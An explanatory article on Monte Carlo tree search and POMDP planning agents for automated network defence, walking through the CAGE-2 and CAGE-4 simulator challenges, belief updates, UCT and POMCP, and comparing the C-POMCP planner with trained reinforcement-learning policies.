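# Tree-search and planning agents for automated cyber defence: training, reliability and oversight

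## What does an automated network defender have to decide?

An automated network defender, or defender agent, is a program that observes a computer network and chooses defensive actions without waiting for a person. Researchers call the field autonomous cyber defence. The main reason to automate defence is speed. An intrusion moves from machine to machine in minutes (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*), while analysts in a security operations centre have to pick it out from alerts that are mostly noise.

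Some defender agents choose each response by simulating what could follow from it, most often with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Nobody can train or test such an agent against live intrusions on a working network, so almost all the evidence comes from simulators. The most used tests are the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions run by The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The first challenge appeared in August 2021, according to *CAGE Challenge 4*, TTCP's official rules for the fourth. All the challenges run on a network simulator called CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym.

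### One intrusion, step by step

The second challenge, CAGE-2, takes place on the network of a small factory. Office workstations sit in one subnet (a section of the network), the servers that support them in another, and the machines that run the factory's operations in a third. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) divides an attack on this network into five steps.

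The attacker starts with root access, meaning full administrative control, on one office workstation. It scans the subnet to find other machines, picks one, and probes it for services, which are programs that accept connections from outside, such as a web server. If a service has a vulnerability, the attacker exploits it and usually gains the limited rights of an ordinary user on that machine. It then turns those rights into root access, a step called privilege escalation that never fails in CAGE-2. Root access on one machine also exposes others linked to it, so the attacker can repeat the cycle through the servers until it has root on the operational server. Its last step is to stop the service the factory depends on.

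*Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) tracks this progress by giving every machine one of five labels: unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised, or root. The defender agent never sees these labels, only a reading of each machine's activity on the same five-value scale. The attacker, legitimate clients and random noise all affect that reading.

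The rules of the fourth challenge, CAGE-4, set how noisy the alerts are. A fast scan by the attacker has a 75% chance of raising an alert, and a slow, stealthy scan has a 25% chance. An ordinary action by a simulated user has a 1% chance of raising a false alert, so ten users who each act at all 500 steps of an episode would set off about 50 false alerts.

In these settings, sensors already on the network do most of the detection, alerting the agent to suspicious connections and processes. The agent then infers from a series of alerts which machines the attacker probably controls, and decides when a closer look is worth the time. Ordinary intrusion detection stops once it finds an attack. Kiely and colleagues note that classifiers trained to recognise attacks offer no countermeasure.

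### The available actions and their costs

The defender has much the same actions in both challenges, although only CAGE-4 lets it block traffic between parts of the network and makes some actions take longer than others. Monitoring runs by default, and the agent must divide its time among the other actions.

| Action | Effect | Duration in CAGE-4 | Cost on a clean machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse | Searches one machine for malicious files | 2 steps | The agent's time |
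| DeployDecoy | Starts a fake service that raises an alert when the attacker touches it and defeats any exploit aimed at it | 2 steps | The agent's time |
| Remove | Stops the processes that monitoring has flagged as malicious | 3 steps | The agent's time |
| Restore | Resets the machine to a known good state | 5 steps | The agent's time, lost work for the machine's user, and a one-point charge |
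| BlockTraffic | Cuts traffic to and from another zone | 1 step | A penalty whenever a user needed the connection |

An agent in CAGE-4 cannot cancel an action once it has begun and must finish it before starting another. Restoring a healthy workstation therefore takes five steps during which the agent cannot respond to a real compromise on a neighbouring machine. Restore also carries a one-point penalty, which Rice and colleagues found in the simulator's code but which is missing from the published penalty tables.

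In CAGE-2 the defender takes one action per step for the entire network, and Restore is the only action that itself loses points. Remove works while the attacker has user rights, but once the attacker has root, only Restore will clear the machine. A defender that acts between the exploit and the escalation can therefore avoid the penalty. If it acts one step later it needs Restore, which in the model built by Hammar and colleagues also wipes out any decoys on the machine. CAGE-4 leaves less time to respond. An attacker that escalates as soon as its exploit succeeds needs two steps to reach root, so a three-step Remove that begins at the same moment finishes too late to prevent it.

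Waiting for more evidence is also risky, because the attacker keeps moving. The decision is hard because the agent has to weigh a small, certain harm now against a larger, uncertain one later, without knowing which machines the attacker controls.

### The decision as a POMDP

Researchers usually describe this kind of problem in terms taken from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) applies those terms to networks, drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists.

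The state is everything about the network that affects what happens next. For CAGE-2, Hammar and colleagues include the attacker's level of access to each machine, the running decoys, the services that still work, the number of clients, and the attacker's last action and strategy. An observation is the part of the state that the agent receives, such as one bit per machine marking an alert. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Hicks and colleagues give typical values of −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

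The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected total reward. Designers often discount later rewards, so the total becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. A value near 1, such as the 0.99 that Hammar and colleagues use, makes an attack ten steps away count almost as much as one in progress.

If the agent could see the whole state, and if the next state depended only on the present one and the chosen action, the problem would be a Markov decision process. A network defender sees only observations, which makes it a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. To specify one, a designer has to supply the following:

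- the possible states, actions, observations and rewards;
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the probability of each observation, given the state and the action;
- the discount factor γ.

Hammar and colleagues proved that CAGE-2 fits this definition and that an optimal policy for it exists. That policy is hard to find because the best action can depend on the whole history of alerts and responses.

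A belief state condenses that history. It is the set of probabilities that the agent assigns to the possible states of the network, and each new observation changes it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = η · P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum over all earlier states s gives the predicted probability of each state s′ after action a. Multiplying by P(o | s′) then gives more weight to states that make the new observation o likely, and η rescales the results so that they add up to one.

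In CAGE-4, a fast scan of a server triggers an alert with probability 0.75, and an ordinary user's activity triggers one with probability 0.01. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that an attacker is running a fast scan, and that otherwise only an ordinary user is active. If an alert arrives, the chance of a scan rises to 43%, because the scan accounts for 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075 of the total probability and the user for 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The same alert would raise a starting estimate of 0.1% to only 7%, and one of 5% to 80%. The agent therefore has to interpret each alert in light of earlier evidence. An alert on a server beside a compromised workstation may justify an immediate response, while the same alert in a quiet part of the network may justify only an Analyse action or none.

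The exact calculation is impractical for a whole network. Ten machines with five possible labels each have nearly ten million possible states, and the work grows with the square of the number of states. Hammar and colleagues instead use a particle filter, which keeps a sample of possible states (1,000 in their experiments), moves each one forward by simulation, and then resamples, favouring those that fit the latest observation.

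### Playbooks, trained policies and planners

Companies already automate some responses with playbooks, which are fixed rules, written by people, that trigger a response when a given alert appears. For example, a playbook might isolate or reinstall a machine when a certain malware signature fires. According to Rice and colleagues, such rules run in production without human involvement. Anyone can read a playbook and predict what it will do. But a simple playbook gives the same response to the same alert whether the chance of an intrusion is 7% or 80%, and it doesn't account for the consequences of that response three steps later.

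Reinforcement learning replaces written rules with a trained policy, usually a neural network. The policy plays through many simulated intrusions and shifts towards actions that earned more reward. Nearly all the computation happens before deployment. CARDIFF-PPO, the trained policy that led the CAGE-2 leaderboard, took about 2,000 minutes to train in the comparison by Hammar and colleagues and then needed about 0.0001 seconds per decision. Its only knowledge of the network comes from training and is stored in its weights. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy was trained by reinforcement learning.

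A planner does most of its computation when it has to choose an action. It simulates possible futures for each available action, starting from its current belief state, and picks the action with the best average result. Monte Carlo tree search runs more simulations of the actions that look promising. The planner that Hammar and colleagues built for CAGE-2 needed no prior training and matched or beat CARDIFF-PPO with 5 to 15 seconds of search per action. Delays that long can be a problem. CAGE-4, for example, gave each entry three hours to play 100 episodes of 500 steps, or about 0.2 seconds per step for all five defenders and the simulator together.

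Planning also requires a model that predicts what each action will do. Hammar and colleagues prove that the effects of defensive actions in CAGE-2 can't be worked out from the defender's observations alone, without knowing the mechanism or running controlled experiments. Their planner uses a simulator to predict these effects, while trained policies need one only during training.

*ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It runs the search during training and teaches a fast policy to imitate the search's choices. That policy can then defend the network without any search.

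### The rules of CAGE-2

In CAGE-2, a single defender protects the whole factory network. At each step it chooses from 145 actions, most of which combine a type of response with a target machine. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes the defender's observation as a string of bits, with a fixed number of bits for each host.

The attackers are scripts. B-line, the direct attacker, has prior knowledge of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander, the exploring attacker, starts without that knowledge and tries to gain privileged access to every machine in a subnet before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether a defender can leave a healthy network alone.

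Kiely and colleagues give the reward for each step as a sum of penalties:

reward = −0.1 × (hosts under root − 1) − (servers under root) − (1 for a Restore) − (10 if the attacker stops the operational service)

The formula subtracts one host because the defender cannot evict the attacker from the workstation where it started. If the attacker holds root on that workstation, two other hosts and one server, and the defender restores a machine, the penalty for that step is 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2 points. The penalty for a Restore equals the penalty for ten steps of root access on an ordinary host or one step on a server, so restoring a workstation in a short episode makes sense mainly to stop the attacker from spreading.

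Episodes last 30, 50 or 100 steps. The organisers ran each defender for 1,000 episodes against every combination of attacker and length.

### The rules of CAGE-4

CAGE-4 is set at a military base that coordinates drones. Its network has a headquarters, two deployed networks with two security zones each, and an undefended contractor network. Four of the five defenders guard one zone each, and the fifth guards the three subnets of the headquarters. They share a single reward, but each sees only its own part of the network. Li and colleagues therefore model the task as a decentralised POMDP, in which several agents with separate observations try to maximise a shared total reward.

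Each defender's standard observation contains the current phase of the mission, the state of the firewalls, two alert bits per machine (one for suspicious processes and one for suspicious connections) and an 8-bit message from each of the other defenders. Each message can take 256 values, which is enough for a rough warning but not for a full account of a zone. In total, a defender of one zone receives 92 numbers per step, and the headquarters defender receives 210.

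The network changes from one episode to the next, so a policy cannot simply memorise a layout. Li and colleagues report 5 to 15 hosts per subnet, each with one to five services, but TTCP's rules specify 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines per zone, which would allow 4 to 16 hosts.

The attacker enters through a random machine in the contractor network, where it always keeps a foothold, and it can gain new ones when a user opens a phishing email. In the official evaluation, a script called FiniteStateRedAgent controls the attacker. The script tracks its access to each host and draws its next action from fixed probabilities. For example, once it has root on a host and has finished exploring the subnet, it stops a service half the time and degrades the host's performance the other half.

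A simulated user works on every host. According to TTCP's *2 Agents*, a tutorial for the challenge, most of the reward comes from how the defence affects these users. The team loses points when a user cannot work or cannot reach a service, and when the attacker completes its attack on a service. These penalties change with the mission. A user in the first operational zone who cannot work loses the team 1 point at the start of the episode and 10 points while that zone's mission is active, so the same Restore can lose more points later in the episode. An episode lasts 500 steps, and the official score is the mean total over 100 episodes.

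### Reading a negative score

Zero is the best possible score in both challenges. In CAGE-2 it would mean that the attacker never gained root beyond its first workstation and that the defender never used Restore. Scores closer to zero are better, but they are comparable only within the same challenge and episode length, because penalties accumulate with every step. In tests by Hammar and colleagues against the direct attacker, CARDIFF-PPO scored −3.57 over 30 steps and −13.69 over 100, an average loss per step of 0.12 and 0.14 points. Each successful attack on the operational service carries a 10-point penalty, so a mean of −13.69 over 100 steps indicates that such attacks rarely succeeded.

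CAGE-4 totals are much larger. Its two reference defenders, both trained by reinforcement learning, have published scores of −193.68 (KEEP, which represents the network as a graph) and −129.53 (H-MARL Expert, which uses a hierarchy of policies). As a rough indication of how low scores can go, a placeholder agent averaged −18,386 in a two-episode trial run (TTCP, 2024). Each score adds damage by the attacker to disruption caused by the defence, so it does not measure the share of attacks stopped. A defender that restores machines too readily can therefore score the same as one that lets an attacker linger.

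## How does tree search choose a defensive action?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) stores the results of its simulated futures in a tree. The root is the present situation, and each path down from it is one sequence of actions and their consequences. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to two papers from 2006, one of them *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006). MCTS first succeeded in the board game Go, where it took computer players from an average amateur level to an advanced one.

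The basic tree search method needs only the rules of the game, without advice on strategy. For a network defender, the rules are a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, an observation and a reward. The simulator has to include the attacker's behaviour as well as the network's.

A defender can't try every plan in the simulator. The 145 actions of CAGE-2 allow about three million sequences of three actions, and each sequence can have many outcomes depending on the attacker. MCTS saves work by neglecting actions that look bad, and the saving grows with the depth of the search. Kocsis and Szepesvári calculate that ignoring half of the actions at every step halves the work for each step of depth, so searching ten steps ahead takes about a thousandth of the work.

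### The four phases

In a simple example, a network has one workstation with one server behind it. An attacker has just gained user rights on the workstation, and we assume for now that the defender can see this. The defender can Restore the workstation, Analyse it, or Wait. The penalties resemble those of CAGE-2.

Each simulation begins with selection, in which the search moves down from the root through the tree built so far, choosing an action at each node and using the simulator to compute the result. For example, it might choose Wait at the root. The attacker then escalates to root on the workstation, which incurs a penalty of 0.1 points. The tree already has a node for this situation, and there the search chooses Restore, which carries a penalty of 1 point. The workstation is now clean, but the attacker has exploited the server in the same step. No earlier simulation reached this situation,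 so selection ends.

The second phase, expansion, adds a node for the new situation. Each simulation adds only one node, so the tree grows deepest along the paths the search visits most.

The third phase estimates how good the new situation is. The simulator continues from there using a simple policy, often a random one, until it reaches a fixed limit. The textbook name for this phase is "simulation", but people also use that word for all four phases together, so "rollout" is clearer. Suppose the rollout loses 4 points.

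In the last phase, backup, the search goes back up the path and records the result at every node. Each action receives the total reward from that point onward. Leaving out discounting, Restore receives −1 − 4 = −5, and Wait receives −0.1 − 5 = −5.1. Waiting cost only 0.1 points at the time, but the damage that followed now counts against it. The search then adds one to each action's visit count and updates its mean:

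new mean = old mean + (result − old mean) / number of visits

An unlucky rollout can therefore change the mean of a new action a great deal, but hardly affects one with hundreds of visits.

Random rollouts give only a crude estimate of an action's value, because a defender that acts at random restores healthy machines and ignores compromised ones. As the tree grows, selection chooses more of the actions in each simulated future, leaving fewer to the rollout. Designers can also write a more sensible rollout policy, or combine the search with neural networks, as Google DeepMind did in its Go program AlphaGo.

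### The upper-confidence rule

During selection, the search has to run more simulations of the action that looks best, to estimate its value precisely. It also has to test the others, since an action may look bad only because its first few rollouts went badly. Mathematicians study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

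Kocsis and Szepesvári treated every node of the tree as a separate bandit problem and applied an existing solution to it. They called the result UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At each node, the search selects the action with the largest value of

mean value + c × √(ln N(parent) / N(child))

N(parent) is the number of simulations that have passed through the node, and N(child) is the number of those that chose the action. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by the constant c. It shrinks each time the search tries the action and grows slowly while the search tries others, so the search never permanently abandons an action. The search first tries each action once, because the formula would divide by zero for an action with no visits.

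Suppose that the search has run 100 simulations from the root, with these results:

| Action | Visits | Mean value | Value with bonus, c = 2 | Value with bonus, c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | 50 | −4.0 | −3.39 | −2.18 |
| Analyse | 30 | −4.5 | −3.72 | −2.15 |
| Wait | 20 | −5.2 | −4.24 | −2.32 |

With c = 2, the bonus for Restore is 2 × √(ln 100 / 50) ≈ 0.61, so its total is −4.0 + 0.61 = −3.39. This is the highest of the three values, so the next simulation starts with Restore. With c = 6, the bonuses are three times as large. Analyse gains more than Restore because it has had fewer visits, and the next simulation starts with Analyse instead.

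In both cases the defender uses the rule only to choose which action to simulate next. It acts on the real network only after the search ends, when it takes the action with the highest mean value, ignoring the bonus. If time ran out after these 100 simulations, it would restore the workstation whether c was 2 or 6. The search can stop at any time and return the best action so far, but the means are less reliable if it stops early.

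A suitable c depends on the scale of the rewards. The original bandit rule assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and uses a constant of √2. Total penalties in a cyber-defence episode can reach tens or thousands of points, so a bonus that small would have almost no effect. *Monte-Carlo planning in large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) sets c to the difference between the highest and lowest totals seen in trial runs. With totals from −20 to 0, c would be 20, and the next simulation in the example above would go to Wait, the action with the worst mean and the fewest visits.

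### Searching without seeing the attacker

So far we have assumed that the defender knows what the attacker controls. A real defender has only its alerts and its belief state. Silver and Veness extended UCT to this case with an algorithm called Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP).

In POMCP, each node of the tree stands for a history instead of a state. A history is the sequence of the defender's actions and observations, such as "Wait, alert, Analyse, nothing found". POMCP starts each simulation by drawing one possible state at random from the belief state, so the workstation may be compromised in one simulation and clean in the next. The simulator generates observations as if the drawn state were true, and each observation determines which branch the simulation takes. Selection, expansion, rollout and backup otherwise work as before.

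The drawn state affects what happens in the simulator but not which action the search selects. Selection uses only the visit counts and means stored for the current history, which combine simulations that started from many different states. If selection could also use the drawn state, the search would plan to restore exactly the compromised machines, which the defender won't be able to identify when it has to act.

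To handle hidden states, POMCP needs only a simulator that can move a single state forward by one step. A search that instead gave each belief state its own node would have to repeat the exact Bayes update at every node, which is too slow in a large problem.

### Updating the belief with particles

POMCP keeps its belief state in a particle filter, whose sampled states are called particles. If a machine is compromised in 100 of 1,000 particles, the defender gives a compromise a probability of 10%. After each real action and observation, the filter updates the set as follows:

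1. Draw a particle at random and run it through the simulator with the action that the defender has just taken.
2. Compare the simulated observation with the real one.
3. If they match, add the resulting state to the new set. If they differ, discard it.
4. Repeat until the new set is full.

Suppose an alert has a probability of 0.8 on a compromised machine and 0.1 on a clean one, and the attacker makes no move during the step. On average, 80 of the 100 compromised particles and 90 of the 900 clean ones will produce an alert. If an alert arrives from the real network, the filter keeps those 170 particles and discards the other 830. The machine is compromised in 80 of the 170, so the belief rises from 10% to 47%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 0.47. Since only 17% of the draws match, refilling the set takes about 5,900 draws. If there had been no alert, the belief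 would have fallen to 20 in 830, or 2.4%.

A change of this size can reverse the decision. Suppose that a Restore costs 1 point whether or not the machine is compromised, and that leaving a compromised machine alone eventually costs 8. Analyse always finds the truth, but the delay allows a real attacker to do 2 points of damage before the Restore. The expected values are then:

| Action | Compromise at 10% | Compromise at 47% |
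|---|---|---|
| Wait | −0.8 | −3.8 |
| Analyse, then Restore if needed | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Restore | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The defender should analyse the machine before the alert and restore it at once afterwards. Analyse repairs nothing, so it is useful here only because the defender can choose its next action based on what it finds. A tree of histories captures this value because it puts "Analyse, malicious file found" and "Analyse, nothing found" on separate branches, each with its own best action.

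POMCP can reuse its search to update the belief. Each simulation stores its current state at every history it passes through. When the defender acts and receives a real observation, the node for that action and observation becomes the new root, and the states stored there become the new particles. POMCP deletes the rest of the tree, since those histories can no longer happen.

A set of particles can miss unlikely possibilities. If the chance of a compromise is 1 in 10,000, a set of 1,000 particles has about a 90% chance of containing no compromised state. If it contains none, later alerts cannot raise the estimated probability of a compromise above zero unless the simulator allows a new intrusion in the meantime. Silver and Veness call this problem particle deprivation. They reduced it by adding copies of existing particles with small random changes. In one case, they added only the copies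 that fitted the latest observation. In a network, a designer could do the same by copying a particle and marking a random machine in it as compromised.

### How POMCP performed in its first tests

Silver and Veness tested POMCP on three problems, none of them in cyber security. In the first, a robot searches a grid for valuable rocks using an unreliable sensor. On a version with about 248,000 states, POMCP needed 4 seconds of search per action to match a leading method that had spent about 1,000 seconds computing a policy in advance. With 1 second per action, POMCP scored 20.0, compared with 21.6 for the precomputed policy and 8.7 for rollouts without a tree. POMCP needed only a simulator, while the other method needed an exact description of the problem's probabilities, broken down into separate parts.

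The second problem was the game Battleship, with 100 actions and about 10¹⁸ states. On average, POMCP sank all the ships more than 50 moves sooner than random play. But rollouts without the search tree did nearly as well, because the available actions differed only slightly in value while the results of individual games varied widely.

The third was a version of Pac-Man in which the player can't see the whole maze. This is the closest of the three to network defence, since the opponents move and the player only sometimes detects them. With no knowledge of strategy, POMCP averaged 260 points and rollouts alone averaged 130. When the researchers told both methods which moves were usually sensible, such as avoiding visible ghosts, POMCP averaged over 300 and rollouts alone averaged 230. The ghosts followed fixed random rules, and the search's simulator contained those rules. Pac-Man also has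 only 4 actions, so a search can test all of them many times in a second.

Hammar and colleagues built the planner C-POMCP for CAGE-2. It extends POMCP with a causal analysis that removes some combinations of actions before the search begins.

### What the convergence result promises

Kocsis and Szepesvári also proved that the probability of UCT returning a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows to infinity. Their main theorem assumes that the state is visible, the number of steps is finite and the rewards are bounded. Under these assumptions, the average error in the estimated value of the root shrinks roughly in proportion to ln(n)/n, where n is the number of simulations.

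The convergence argument starts at the bottom of the tree and works up. At the last decision before the end of the episode, choosing an action is an ordinary bandit problem, and the upper-confidence rule gradually concentrates on the best action. The averages passed to the node above then approach their correct values, so the same reasoning applies there and at each level up to the root. Rewards at the upper nodes drift while the lower nodes are still improving, so Kocsis and Szepesvári had to extend the bandit theory to drifting rewards. Their paper sketches the main proof and, for lack of space, omits most of the supporting proofs.

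The theorem concerns unlimited search, so it doesn't show how many simulations are enough for a particular network. Its bound on the probability of choosing a wrong action is C × (1/n)ᵏ, where n is the number of simulations. The exponent k depends on the square of Δ/36, where Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the next best, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a gap of 0.1, that square is about 0.000008, so the bound falls far too slowly to be useful in practice.

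UCT did much better than this in experiments on randomly generated game trees. It found the correct move after a similar number of simulations to alpha-beta search, the standard method for such games. The number of simulations still grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves available per turn and D is the tree's depth, so doubling the depth roughly squares the number of simulations.

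Silver and Veness proved that the guarantee also holds when the state is hidden, provided that the belief state is exactly correct. A set of particles only approximates the belief state. The guarantee also applies only to the simulated network, so a longer search approaches the best action for that network, which may not be the best one for the real network.

Some researchers doubt that UCT is the right choice even when the simulator is good. Its bandit rule was designed for a gambler who loses money on every bad play, but a bad action in a simulation only uses computing time. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue from theory and experiments that UCT is unlikely to be the best form of tree search for an agent that plans each action as it goes.

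### An early use in network defence

Researchers applied this kind of planning to networks before the first CAGE challenge. *Optimal Defense Policies for Partially Observable Spreading Processes on Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis, 2015) proposed an automated defence based on a graph of how attackers combine vulnerabilities. The same researchers addressed larger networks in *A POMDP Approach to the Dynamic Defense of Large-Scale Cyber Networks* (2018) and explained the approach in a book chapter, *Control-Theoretic Approaches to Cyber-Security* (2019).

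Their model uses an attack graph, which lists the exploits available on a network, what an attacker needs before trying each one, and what the attacker gains if it succeeds. For example, one exploit might require access to a certain port on a file server and give the attacker a user account there, which the next exploit might require. The state of the network is the set of capabilities the attacker has gained so far. With 50 possible capabilities, there are up to about 10¹⁵ states.

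The defender uses noisy alerts to update its belief about the attacker's capabilities. It then blocks exploits by changing the system, for instance by closing a port between two machines, which also disrupts legitimate users to some extent. Miehling and colleagues intend these measures to hold off an attack until staff can investigate and install a patch, which can take more than five months after a vulnerability is discovered.

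The defender starts from its current belief, samples chains of exploits that the attacker might follow, and compares the expected costs under different defensive actions. This avoids calculating the best response to every possible belief in advance, which would be intractable. Miehling and colleagues report that this approach produces good policies on large networks and scales much better than planning in advance.

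The probabilities in the model are uncertain because attacks are targeted and seldom repeated, so there is little data for estimating how an attacker will behave. A real attacker may also change its behaviour over time. Some conclusions may hold even if the probabilities are inaccurate, such as which points in the attack graph are bottlenecks worth defending. The defender can also consider several models of the attacker at once and update its estimate of which is correct, but this takes more computation.

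The chapter also examines a defender that uses no probabilities and prepares for the worst event consistent with its observations. This accounts for attackers who change their behaviour. However, the defender has no distribution to sample from, so it cannot plan by sampling, and the remaining calculations are much harder. It may also overreact. An attacker who understood such a defender could deliberately trigger its strongest responses, making it shut down its own network's services.

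## How well does searching before each action work?

C-POMCP, the planner Hammar and colleagues built for CAGE-2 in 2024, runs a new tree search before every action and performs about as well as the trained policy CARDIFF-PPO.

Those results are now two years old. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) reported better scores for a trained policy that does no search. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a planner that matched C-POMCP and needed much less time per decision. Researchers have also moved to a harder test, CAGE-4, which Rice and colleagues use to compare learned teams of defenders. But CAGE-2 still offers the most direct comparison between searching and training.

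### The causal model

The C in C-POMCP stands for "causal". Hammar and colleagues studied the source code of CAGE-2 and rewrote the game as a structural causal model, which is a list of variables, each with a function that computes its value from its direct causes and random noise. For example, the attacker's access to a machine depends on its access one step earlier, the attacker's last action, the decoys on the machine and whether the exploit happens to succeed. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces a causal graph.

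Defensive actions override some of these functions. Analyse sets a machine's activity reading to the attacker's true access, and DeployDecoy switches on a decoy. Remove and Restore both return a machine to the "scanned" level, not to "unknown", so in this model the attacker can exploit it again without repeating the scan.

The planner needs the causal graph and a simulator. Hammar and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume that a defender knows every detail of the model, but reasonable to assume that it knows the graph.

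At each step, C-POMCP first updates its belief state. POMCP draws particles until enough of them match the real observation, but C-POMCP moves each of its 1,000 particles forward once and then resamples. In the earlier example, where 17% of draws matched the alert, C-POMCP would need 1,000 simulated steps, compared with about 5,900 for POMCP.

### Removing actions that cannot help

C-POMCP then uses the causal graph to prune the search tree, keeping only actions that belong to a "possibly optimal minimal intervention set". A set of variables qualifies if no smaller part of it would always do as well, and if changing those variables is the best choice in at least one model with the same graph. For example, C-POMCP leaves out the Analyse action at the last decision of an episode, because no later action can use what it finds.

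Finding these sets exactly is at least as hard as solving the whole POMDP, so Hammar and colleagues approximate them. They reduce the graph to two consecutive time steps and remove every variable whose value the belief state already settles. They then connect the remaining variables to the total reward by assuming that the defender will follow a simple base policy from then on. An existing algorithm finds the sets for this smaller graph. In CAGE-2, it always excludes three kinds of action:

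- starting a decoy that is already running;
- using Remove or Restore on a machine that is not compromised, according to the belief state;
- using Analyse or DeployDecoy on a machine that is compromised, according to the belief state.

Ruling out actions shrinks the search by a larger factor with each step it looks ahead. Suppose a network has ten machines, and the defender can analyse, clean or restore each one or start any of four decoys on it. That makes 70 actions and 343,000 sequences of three actions. If one machine is compromised and the other nine already run all their decoys, only 11 actions remain, because the defender can clean or restore the compromised machine or analyse any of the others. If the same 11 actions remain for three steps, they form 1,331 sequences. In CAGE-2 itself, Hammar and colleagues measured a reduction of around 90–95% in the size of the tree.

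C-POMCP prunes actions based on its belief state, so an incorrect belief can remove the right action. If a machine is compromised but no particle marks it as compromised, the search will not include restoring it, however long it runs.

### The search and its rollouts

C-POMCP searches the remaining actions with POMCP's tree search. Its rollouts follow the base policy, which in the experiments was to do nothing. Each rollout lasted four steps and counted no later penalties, so the first estimate for a new situation was the damage that an unopposed attacker would do in four steps. The search would miss an attack that needed a fifth step until the tree had grown deeper. Hammar and colleagues note that a designer could instead use an expert's rules as the base policy and estimate what follows the rollout with values learned by reinforcement learning.

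### What the optimality theorem requires

Hammar and colleagues proved that the action C-POMCP chooses converges to an optimal one. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- the defender has a simulator of the causal model;
- the numbers of machines, actions and clients are finite, and so are the penalties;
- the episode has a finite number of steps;
- the pruning is exact;
- the number of particles and the search time both grow without limit;
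- the constant c in the upper-confidence rule is large enough for the bonus to cover the errors in the estimated values.

The experiments did not meet all of these conditions. Particles and time were limited. Hammar and colleagues show that their approximate pruning is exact when the base policy is optimal, but the base policy of doing nothing is far from optimal in CAGE-2. They also chose c = 0.5 by random search over settings, not from the theorem's condition.

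The proven rate of convergence, like UCT's, is too slow to be useful in practice. With K actions per step and T steps, the bound on the error after n simulations contains the term Kᵀ/n. Even with 10 actions left after pruning and a 30-step episode, Kᵀ is 10³⁰, so this term falls below 1 only after more than 10³⁰ simulations.

### Results against the scripted attackers

Hammar and colleagues tested C-POMCP and plain POMCP with search times from 0.05 to 30 seconds per action. The table gives each method's mean scores against the direct attacker over 100 steps.

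| Search time per action | C-POMCP | POMCP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | −25.05 | −38.71 |
| 0.1 s | −21.28 | −38.02 |
| 0.5 s | −18.08 | −34.92 |
| 1 s | −17.42 | −34.50 |
| 5 s | −13.23 | −33.06 |
| 15 s | −12.98 | −30.88 |
| 30 s | −13.32 | −29.51 |

C-POMCP did better with 0.05 seconds of search than POMCP did with 30 seconds. Both planners used the same number of particles and the same rollouts, so C-POMCP's pruning probably accounts for most of the gap. C-POMCP stopped improving at about 5 seconds, and its scores at 5, 15 and 30 seconds differ by less than the variation between runs.

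CARDIFF-PPO scored −13.69 in the same test, only 0.46 points behind C-POMCP at 5 seconds. The standard deviations are 0.43 for C-POMCP and 0.53 for CARDIFF-PPO, and each figure comes from only three random seeds. Hammar and colleagues acknowledge that not all the differences are statistically significant. The safest reading is that the two defenders performed equally well.

Against the exploring attacker, C-POMCP scored −15.87 with 15 seconds of search, compared with −17.16 for CARDIFF-PPO and −44.27 for POMCP with 30 seconds of search. Cutting the search to 0.05 seconds lowered C-POMCP's score much less against this attacker, to −18.29.

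A further test chose one of the two attackers at random. All 21 of C-POMCP's scores in this test are within 0.01 points of the average of its scores against the two attackers separately. Scores from new runs would normally differ a little from that average by chance, as CARDIFF-PPO's do. C-POMCP's scores therefore look like they were calculated from the earlier results, so they are weak evidence that the planner can work out which attacker it faces.

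Hammar and colleagues also describe C-POMCP as two orders of magnitude more efficient than CARDIFF-PPO in computing time. They base this on regret, the gap between a method's score and the best known score, summed over every minute of computing. CARDIFF-PPO builds up regret throughout its training, while C-POMCP performs well from the first minute. Regret measures how soon a good defender is ready but leaves out the computing time needed to run it. C-POMCP has to repeat its search in every episode. At 15 seconds per action, a 100-step episode takes 25 minutes, so after 80 episodes C-POMCP has used as much time as CARDIFF-PPO's entire 2,000 minutes of training.

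### Changing the network layout

The largest difference between the two defenders appeared when Hammar and colleagues randomised the layout of the office and server subnets at the start of each episode. CARDIFF-PPO's score fell from −13.69 to −429, while the paper reports −13.32 for C-POMCP and −29.51 for POMCP. Hammar and colleagues conclude that CARDIFF-PPO had overfitted to the network it trained on, and that layout changes do not affect the planners. Hammar's thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), repeats the claim that C-POMCP adapts to such changes.

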